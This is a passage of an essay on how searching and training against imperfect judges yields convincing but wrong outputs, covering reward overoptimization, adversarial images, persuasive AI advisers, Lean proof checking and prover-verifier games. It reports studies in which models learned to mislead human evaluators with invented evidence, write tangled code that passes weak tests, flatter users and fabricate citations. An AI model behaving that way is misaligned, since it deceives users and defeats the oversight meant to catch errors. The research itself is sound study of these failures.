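Independent normal noise can't produce a falling curve, so Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal failures, in which selection pushes answers outside the range the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the answers they chose got worse more slowly.

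That experiment used models from the GPT-3 generation, and it gave no clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They proved that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln *M*, *K*))

Here *M* is the number of comparisons available to train the proxy, and *K* is the amount of selection, equal to *d*² for best-of-*n*. Once *K* passes ln *M*, more searching can't raise this ceiling, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify a better answer. Since *K* is close to ln *n* − 1, the largest useful *n* grows roughly in proportion to *M*.

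To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and searches of up to 8,192 answers. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score that each proxy could reach. The predicted curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. Its exact shape is less certain, because a curve based on ln *M* fitted the smallest proxy's results about equally well.

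The point at which searching stops helping therefore depends on how much the judge has learned, and further learning helps only a little. Under the square-root rule, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues also note that other researchers found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model, and that combining several reward models can reduce the damage.

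### The unmeasured tail of human error

None of this work measures how often people make extremely large errors when judging arguments, so nobody knows whether the heavy-tail result applies to human judges. Gao and colleagues say their experiment leaves out human mistakes, such as choosing an answer that only appears to be what one wants.

The closest evidence comes from Kwa and colleagues, who examined two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. An automated search for strings with extremely high scores found only modest improvements. These results suggest light tails, but they describe reward models' total scores rather than the errors in people's judgments.

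The human tail would be hard to measure. Researchers would need an independent way to judge each argument's merit, and many thousands of arguments, because the errors that matter are rare. Whether the tail is heavy also depends on the scale. If convincingness is measured as a change in probability, no error can exceed 1, so the tail can't be heavy in the strict sense. If it is measured as a change in log-odds, there is no such limit. Kwa and colleagues point out that even a bounded distribution can behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range a search covers.

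Because of this objection, we can't confidently claim that long searches return arguments no better than average. But it gives much weaker support to the claim that long searches are safe, because light tails guarantee a good argument only when errors are independent of merit. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, although the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on merit, but they allow that the models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

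## Persuasive arguments as adversarial inputs to human judgment

Some of the clearest examples of a search exploiting a judge's errors come from image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a probability for each label on a fixed list. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reprints a standard example in which a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it a gibbon after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see.

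The altered photograph is an adversarial input, meaning one found by searching for inputs that a judge gets wrong. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual search. Making one pixel slightly redder shifts the classifier's probabilities slightly. The search program calculates which small changes across the whole picture would most favour the wrong label, makes them, and repeats. A limit on how far any pixel can change keeps the picture recognizable.

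These errors are rare unless someone looks for them. Elsayed and colleagues tested their altered pictures on two classifiers they had not used in the search, and the pictures fooled those classifiers 57% to 89% of the time. When they turned the same pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture, the classifiers' answers changed less than 1.5% of the time.

### What the comparison claims

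Applied to arguments, the comparison makes three claims:

1. Some arguments convince people despite having little or no merit.
2. A search for convincing arguments will find them.
3. A person who hears one can't tell it from a sound argument by how convinced she feels.

The limit on pixel changes keeps the right answer the same, so a new label must be a mistake. Arguments for a fixed conclusion need no such limit, but they are harder to study. Anyone can see that the altered panda is still a panda, but when people are the judges, researchers need some other way to know the right answer.

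### Adversarial pictures and human viewers

Elsayed and colleagues also tested their pictures on 38 people. They had added a layer to ten classifiers that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does, then searched for changes that fooled all ten at once. Each picture appeared for about a sixteenth of a second, and the viewer chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, and 22 were less accurate than on pictures with the same changes added upside down. When neither label was right, as with an airplane altered towards "dog", people chose the label the changes favoured more often than chance would predict.

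Viewers with unlimited time were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that slower processing in the brain may correct such errors. Alternatively, people with plenty of time may have weaknesses that a search on classifiers doesn't find.

Veerabadran and colleagues did find a very small effect with unlimited time. They showed people two versions of the same picture, altered towards different labels, and asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. When no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, people picked the predicted version 52% of the time. A classifier not used to make the alterations picked it 85.3% of the time.

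*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much larger effects from image changes found by searching on classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. With larger but still limited changes, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the search targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Changes of the same size found on an ordinary classifier had almost no effect.

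These viewers may not have been mistaken, since a picture altered towards "dog" may really have acquired doglike features. Similarly, Elsayed and colleagues note that a patch that makes classifiers output "toaster" from many angles also looks rather like a toaster to people. By analogy, an argument that misled many people would probably resemble a good argument and have some of its features.

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can guess a machine's mistakes. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people in total. In the first, participants looked at 48 strange patterns that a classifier had confidently labelled as familiar objects. For each pattern, they chose between the classifier's label and a label from another pattern. They picked the classifier's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

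Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these experiments and found less agreement than the original report suggested. When people chose among all 48 labels, they matched the machine on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% expected by chance. In a new experiment, each of the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the pattern, such as an orange curve. Agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, although the classifier had been over 99% confident. People seem to have made educated guesses from colours and shapes.

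### Advisers who argue for wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments directly, whereas evidence about pictures can only suggest how arguments affect people. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options and a known answer, and rated their confidence each time. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, who argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct.

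In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many participants switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Adviser previously always right | Previously half right | Previously always wrong |
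|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about. The adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 model, argued for the truth about half the time. Students who saw the correct answers learned to trust a reliable adviser more than an unreliable one, but those who didn't see them followed every kind of adviser equally often.

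The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test for the adviser. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, 48% of students gave up their correct answer when the adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, compared with 38% when it had always been right, though that difference could easily be random variation. Only about 3% would have switched by chance.

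The fourth experiment recruited adults online and compared a newer model, GPT-5, with other participants acting as advisers. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65%. A good track record helped the AI considerably but made no clear difference for the humans. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers who had to defend an answer they didn't understand may have explained it badly even when it was right.

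These results allow a rough estimate of how strongly an adviser's success indicates that its answer is true. In the conversations that permit a fair comparison, AI advisers persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them when arguing for a true answer and 71% when arguing for a false one. The likelihood ratio is 81/71, or 1.14, so an adviser's success would justify raising the probability that its answer is true from 50% to only 53%. The gap between the two rates was about 1 percentage point for people who began 50% sure of their own answer and 17 points for those who began 90% sure.

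People could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers they had disagreed with and 48% of the false ones. But rejecting some false answers didn't make them warier of the adviser later. Even in the first experiment, where students saw that the adviser had been wrong four times and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, 61% took its advice on the fifth question.

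The study supports the first claim strongly and the third partly, but it doesn't test the second, because nobody tried many arguments and kept the best. A language model could mislead people on these questions with the first argument it wrote. The questions were tricky, since students got only about half right at the start, and participants weren't paid for accuracy. Jones and colleagues also measured beliefs immediately after each conversation, so the effects may not have lasted.

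Some false answers were hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The correct answer is day 9. AI advisers told to argue for day 5 gave up in 54% of their conversations, compared with 4% across all questions.

### The cues that arguments can exploit

A listener who can't check an argument has to judge it by cues that usually accompany good arguments. The best-studied cue is the number of factual claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. But the methods that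 made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In a second experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) pitted AI models against elite competitive debaters. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. Even after the debaters had received coaching, the AI moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed.

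The coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, without a statistically detectable gain in persuasiveness. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because at 0.30 points per claim the expected gain was about half a point, too small for the experiment to detect.

Being persuaded by facts isn't necessarily an error, since facts are often good reasons to believe something. *Just the Facts* (2026) asked people whose belief in a conspiracy theory had fallen after talking to an AI what had persuaded them. Most mentioned facts, evidence and logic; far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But a large number of claims can mislead listeners who give credit for claims they haven't checked, and checking takes time. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made a median of seven checkable claims per conversation.

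Jones and colleagues classified what happened in their 3,563 conversations, and flattery was the only feature they found in the adviser's first message that predicted success. The odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when that message contained flattery. The analysis adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so advisers may simply have flattered people who were already receptive.

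On confidence, Jones and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung, in which people who received no feedback put more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. Trusting such advisers is sensible for someone who is usually right, but an adviser can easily exploit this tendency by sounding sure.

Fluency has the weakest support of these cues. In the third experiment, 42% of students adopted the answer of an adviser they could talk to, compared with 17% when a message only stated the answer. But the adviser also gave reasons and replied to objections, so its fluency may have contributed little.

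### Time, other people and the number of trials

One defence that people have and classifiers lack is the ability to stop and think. Extra time protected most viewers in the picture experiments. It might protect listeners too, although Jones and colleagues did not vary the time available. Conversations in their first experiment could last five minutes but averaged 1.2 minutes. Students were harder to persuade if they said they enjoyed effortful thinking, but not if they claimed expertise in the subject.

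People can also decline to draw a conclusion. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, but a classifier can only output the label that fits best. A reader can likewise find an argument compelling and still not believe it. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes a decision to do this with arguments about ancient history. Jones and colleagues made participants choose one of two answers, but let them report no confidence in their choice. Most reported some confidence. In the first experiment, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards.

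Information from outside the argument also helps. In the third experiment, showing people the correct answers cut the always-wrong adviser's success rate from 48% to 21%. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that chatbots are less persuasive when they disclose that they are trying to persuade. Outside the laboratory, though, clear feedback often comes late or never, and persuaders may not disclose their intent.

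Asking a friend to check an argument works only if the friend isn't fooled by it too. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used a search to create 1,008 pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to label them. The label most other people chose predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The classifiers used to make a picture predicted that choice only about half the time, no better than chance. This suggests that an argument that fools a person may well fool her friends, even though one that fools an AI judge may not fool people. This is only an analogy, because the pictures had no correct label and so agreeing about them was not an error.

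Persuasion experiments also suggest that different people respond similarly to persuasion. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the AI personal information about its listener added only 0.43 percentage points to its persuasive effect. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear advantage for AI over human persuaders in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners.

Each search by Reznik and colleagues could try up to 11,000 candidate pictures, using only the classifiers' scores. No one person will sit through thousands of versions of an argument, but this is weaker protection than it appears, because a persuader can spread the trials over many people with similar weaknesses.

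A persuader can also search for convincing arguments by using a model as a stand-in for human judges. Gaziv and colleagues used classifiers, rather than human responses, to find image changes that altered what people saw. The method worked only with classifiers whose weaknesses resembled human ones. For arguments, the stand-in would be a model that predicts which replies will change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues built such a model for their 2025 study, using more than 56,000 conversations.

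## When searching hard for an argument is safe

Mathematicians regularly search for arguments for a fixed conclusion. They pick a conjecture, a statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and may try one approach after another for decades. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. People produced failed proofs of it for over three centuries before Andrew Wiles completed a correct one in the 1990s. Nobody trusts his proof less because so many others failed, since mathematicians can check each step. A sales pitch found after such a long search would deserve great suspicion because it can't be checked that way.

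### Soundness and completeness

Computer scientists describe a checker by two properties:

- **Soundness:** if a claim is false, the checker rejects every argument for it.
- **Completeness:** if a claim is true, the checker accepts at least one argument for it.

The case against long searches assumed that an argument's convincingness is its merit plus the judge's error. When the judge can only accept or reject, the dangerous error is accepting an argument for a false claim. A reliable checker is sound, meaning it never makes that error, so even an endless search can't find an argument that would make it accept a false claim.

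A merely strict judge offers no such guarantee, as the example of the thousand worthless arguments showed. Making her stricter only increases the number of attempts it takes to fool her. Even if her chance of accepting a worthless argument is one in a billion, there is a 63% chance that she will accept at least one in a billion independent attempts.

Completeness matters less to the audience than soundness. A checker that rejected everything would be sound, though useless. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no proof checker for arithmetic can be both sound and complete. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a checker for proofs in ordinary language that very rarely passed a bad proof. Of 56 proofs that experts considered fully correct, it wrongly reported errors in 11 and marked 4 as incomplete. Such mistakes waste the writer's time, but readers can still rely on the proofs that pass.

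### Proofs that people read and proofs that computers check

Even careful human readers can accept an invalid proof. A formal proof removes most of the need to trust them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. Its kernel, the part that checks proofs, tests whether each step follows from the rules, regardless of who wrote the proof, how many attempts came before it or how persuasive it sounds.

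Formal proofs used to be too laborious for most research. Hales reports that formally proving the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

A month later, OpenAI released the results of a large search. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. An unreliable judge would make a search of that size risky. If the model had failed on 3,600 problems and its judge had mistaken 1% of those failures for proofs, the results would have included 36 false proofs.

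OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of these three did, as Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. This is weak evidence for Lean, since a single error caused all three withdrawals and most of the papers had no Lean code. The better reason to trust the checked proofs is that a wrong sign produces a step that doesn't follow, and Lean's kernel rejects such steps. OpenAI's release notes, quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), similarly warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

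Even proofs that specialists have relied on for decades can contain mistakes. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and thousands of journal pages. While formalizing it, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems it uses (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). They proved that theorem another way, so the classification still holds.

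### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean can check that a proof proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement in Lean.

A mistake that makes the statement true but trivial is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set has a maximum, meaning there is one point where the function is at least as high as at every other. Reversing the order of "there is" and "every" gives the statement that for every point there is one where the function is at least as high. That is always true, because each point can serve as its own answer. Lean would accept a one-line proof,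 and a careless reader might think the proof establishes the real theorem. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, 19% of an AI system's formal statements changed the meaning in some way.

Searching can make this worse. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled (Lean accepted it as well formed) and two language models agreed that it kept the original meaning. One system could test its drafts in Lean and revise them. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but were faithful for only 57.7%. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of its gain in compiling, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the test of meaning. The system was searching for translations that Lean would accept, and Lean cannot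 check whether a translation keeps the original meaning.

A reader also has to find out which statement the code proves. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in the OpenAI release, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

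Checking a statement can be a large job. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem has a proof. If a definition described the wrong group, the theorem's list would probably omit a real group, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove.

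A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof published with it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two proofs of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that they don't match. An AI system translating a flawed argument into Lean can repair or replace it along the way. The formal theorem is proved either way, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument still has to check it.

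### Bugs in the checker

A bug in a proof checker can make it accept a proof of a false statement. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. The proof checker Lean accepted it. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. Three days later, another user reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of that user's report.

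This was an adversarial input to a program instead of a human judge. The consequences were worse in one respect than those of misleading a person, who may still judge the next argument correctly. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts one contradiction can be made to accept any claim.

The false proof also passed nanoda, a checker that a different programmer had written, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's current version had already fixed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, gives some. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the system found.

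*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October, Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, as long as the underlying set theory is consistent. Bugs in the compiler that turns its code into a running program could still cause errors. To guard against them, the developers translated con-leche into another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

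A flaw in Lean's logic itself is much less likely than a programming mistake. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory plus an assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore be a startling discovery about the foundations of mathematics.

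### Prover-verifier games

Most claims have no formal proof, so some researchers have tried to train better judges of ordinary explanations. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct.

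The researchers told the prover to play one of two roles. They rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role. In the most effective version, they compared each solution's score with the average for the same problem and role. If a solution scored above average, the difference was added to the prover's reward when the answer suited the role and subtracted when it didn't. Any other solution received −1.

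OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions changed between rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third, all its arithmetic was correct, but it misread the problem, making Shawna five times as old as Aliya and Shawna's father 75.

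After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest deceptions, so the prover had to find new ones, which took longer each time. After the first round, no attack fooled a verifier built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, at least within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers ten times smaller remained vulnerable to some attacks for several rounds.

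Kirchner and colleagues proved that in an idealized game, where the prover can write any solution at all, a stable outcome exists exactly when the verifier can be complete and sound. Real models fall short of this ideal, so the researchers aimed for a verifier that accepts few wrong solutions when the prover does a limited amount of searching. This doesn't guarantee that the verifier will reject wrong solutions found by a longer search.

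They also asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds. Over the rounds, people became more accurate on helpful solutions and less accurate on sneaky ones. The drop in accuracy on sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study with design flaws, and people still caught a fairly high share of them. If the drop is real, a searcher could practise on a small model and find arguments that also mislead people.

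The training made the prover's solutions easier to check but less often correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that a prover trained only for correct answers solved about 80% of the problems, compared with 60% for the helpful prover. But people made nearly twice as many errors judging a model's solutions after it was trained only for correctness.

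To avoid this problem, Kim and Lee first trained a solver to get the right answer, then a translator to rewrite its solution in a form the verifier could check. A sneaky translator, which knew the right answer, argued for wrong ones. On 1,024 test problems, the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while a model trained on the ordinary game was correct 22.3% of the time. The ordinary game may have done so badly partly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing a proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

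Their translator argues for a fixed conclusion, since it has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong. Training never gives it a positive reward for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer, but this safeguard is possible only because the researchers know the right answer. Persuasion training on questions without known answers lacks it.

### Experiments, forecasts and courts

Most important claims fall between a formal proof and a sales pitch, because people can check some parts of the case but not others. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a test wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time when none exists, so a researcher who tries twenty independent analyses of ineffective treatments has a 64% chance of at least one false success. Repeating the chosen experiment on new participants brings the risk back to 5%, however many analyses came before, unless the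 experiment has a design flaw that can produce the same wrong answer every time.

Journal reviewers rarely repeat experiments. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a May 2025 paper that reported that ChatGPT had "large positive" effects on students' performance. Other publications had cited the paper hundreds of times before its publisher retracted it over concerns about its reliability.

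Outcomes eventually provide a very good check on forecasts, since no argument can change what happened. But an outcome tests only the prediction, not the reasoning behind it. If 1,024 people guess at random on ten yes-or-no events, on average one will get all ten right and may seem to have a method. For predictions about the distant future, the check also comes too late to help anyone decide what to do.

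Courts can often establish where a phone was or whose blood was on a knife, but they have no comparable test for what a defendant intended. Cross-examination can expose a false statement about the phone. It is less effective against a lawyer who has tried many accounts of the defendant's motives, all consistent with the physical evidence, and chosen the one mock jurors found most convincing.

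## What happens when AI systems are trained to convince

During training, an AI model can try tens of thousands of arguments and have a judge score each one, whereas a lawyer might test a few dozen accounts of a defendant's motives on mock jurors. Researchers who know the right answers can then check whether the model's arguments became more truthful or only more convincing.

### Training on ratings and on changes of belief

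Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. People rate or compare a model's answers.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict those ratings.
3. The language model answers many questions, and the reward model scores the answers.
4. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

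Unlike best-of-*n* selection, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so each new batch builds on whatever scored well in the last.

Persuasion training replaces ratings with a reward for how far the model shifts a judge's belief toward an assigned conclusion. The developer measures this by asking the judge how likely the conclusion is before and after hearing the model's argument. Unlike the helpful prover in a prover-verifier game, the model is not penalized for convincing the judge of something false. In RLHF nobody assigns the conclusion, but the reward still depends on whether an answer looks right.

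A short calculation shows how much of the improvement is real. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model. If *c* is the strength of the penalty, training would ideally multiply each answer's original probability by exp(score/*c*), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the score is merit plus an independent judgment error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations *s* and *t* as in the shrinkage formula. Since exp(score/*c*) equals exp(merit/*c*) × exp(error/*c*), training shifts the two parts separately:

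rise in average merit = *s*²/*c*

rise in average error = *t*²/*c*

Merit's share of the gain is *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²), the same weight *w* that shrinkage uses. Weakening the penalty increases the gains from both merit and error but doesn't change this share. If nothing the model can learn would make its answers more accurate, *s* is zero and the whole gain comes from error.

### Human evaluators and wrong answers

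In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of training on two tasks with known answers, reading comprehension and computer programming. In the reading task, the model was given a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers, and argued for its choice.

The researchers then hired people to judge the results. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

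The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions, and the other on general preferences from ChatBotArena, a site where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

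| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

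Evaluators approved of the trained models' answers more often, although the answers were barely more correct. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

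Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to see through. It might start by defending answer A and finish by defending B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In an argument about academic publishing, it made up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and their tangled code made the mistakes harder to find by reading.

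Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actually being correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Since the training method was the same, the problem with the other models seems to be what they were rewarded for.

### The dispute over the missing text

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading task had given the model little chance of being right. The program cut each passage to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as lacking enough information to answer the questions.

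The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which means that *s* in the calculation above was close to zero.

They then gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Once the language model could find the right answer and the reward model could recognize it, giving the right answer was a good way to earn reward.

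In a further run with the new model and the reasoning step, but with the text cut again, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. Access to the text therefore explains the large gain in accuracy, but changing the model or adding the reasoning step seems to have been enough to prevent a decline. Chandna and colleagues go too far when they attribute the original decline entirely to the missing text.

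They also tested only one of the three setups. They did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how often their corrected model's wrong answers would fool people. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Even so, they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

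Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common, especially at companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

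The reply would be stronger if the original paper had mentioned either choice. Real evaluators often can't check everything, but developers normally try to give a model the information its task requires. The study is good evidence that a model can learn to mislead people when it can't find the truth and its judge can't check its answers, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF creates those conditions.

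Other evidence suggests that human ratings do reward some errors. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed Anthropic's preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made answers more agreeable but less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun flattering users so much that it was unreliable.

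Invented references may be another example. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) put 900 questions to open models at different stages of training. The rate of fabrication was 4.8% in base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models but not in most of the base models. A simple rating model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed, scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

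One would expect this result if raters had rewarded the appearance of scholarship. But Naboulsi also predicted that training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and it didn't. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply references they didn't have. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training, which the study did not do.

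### Persuasiveness and accuracy in political conversations

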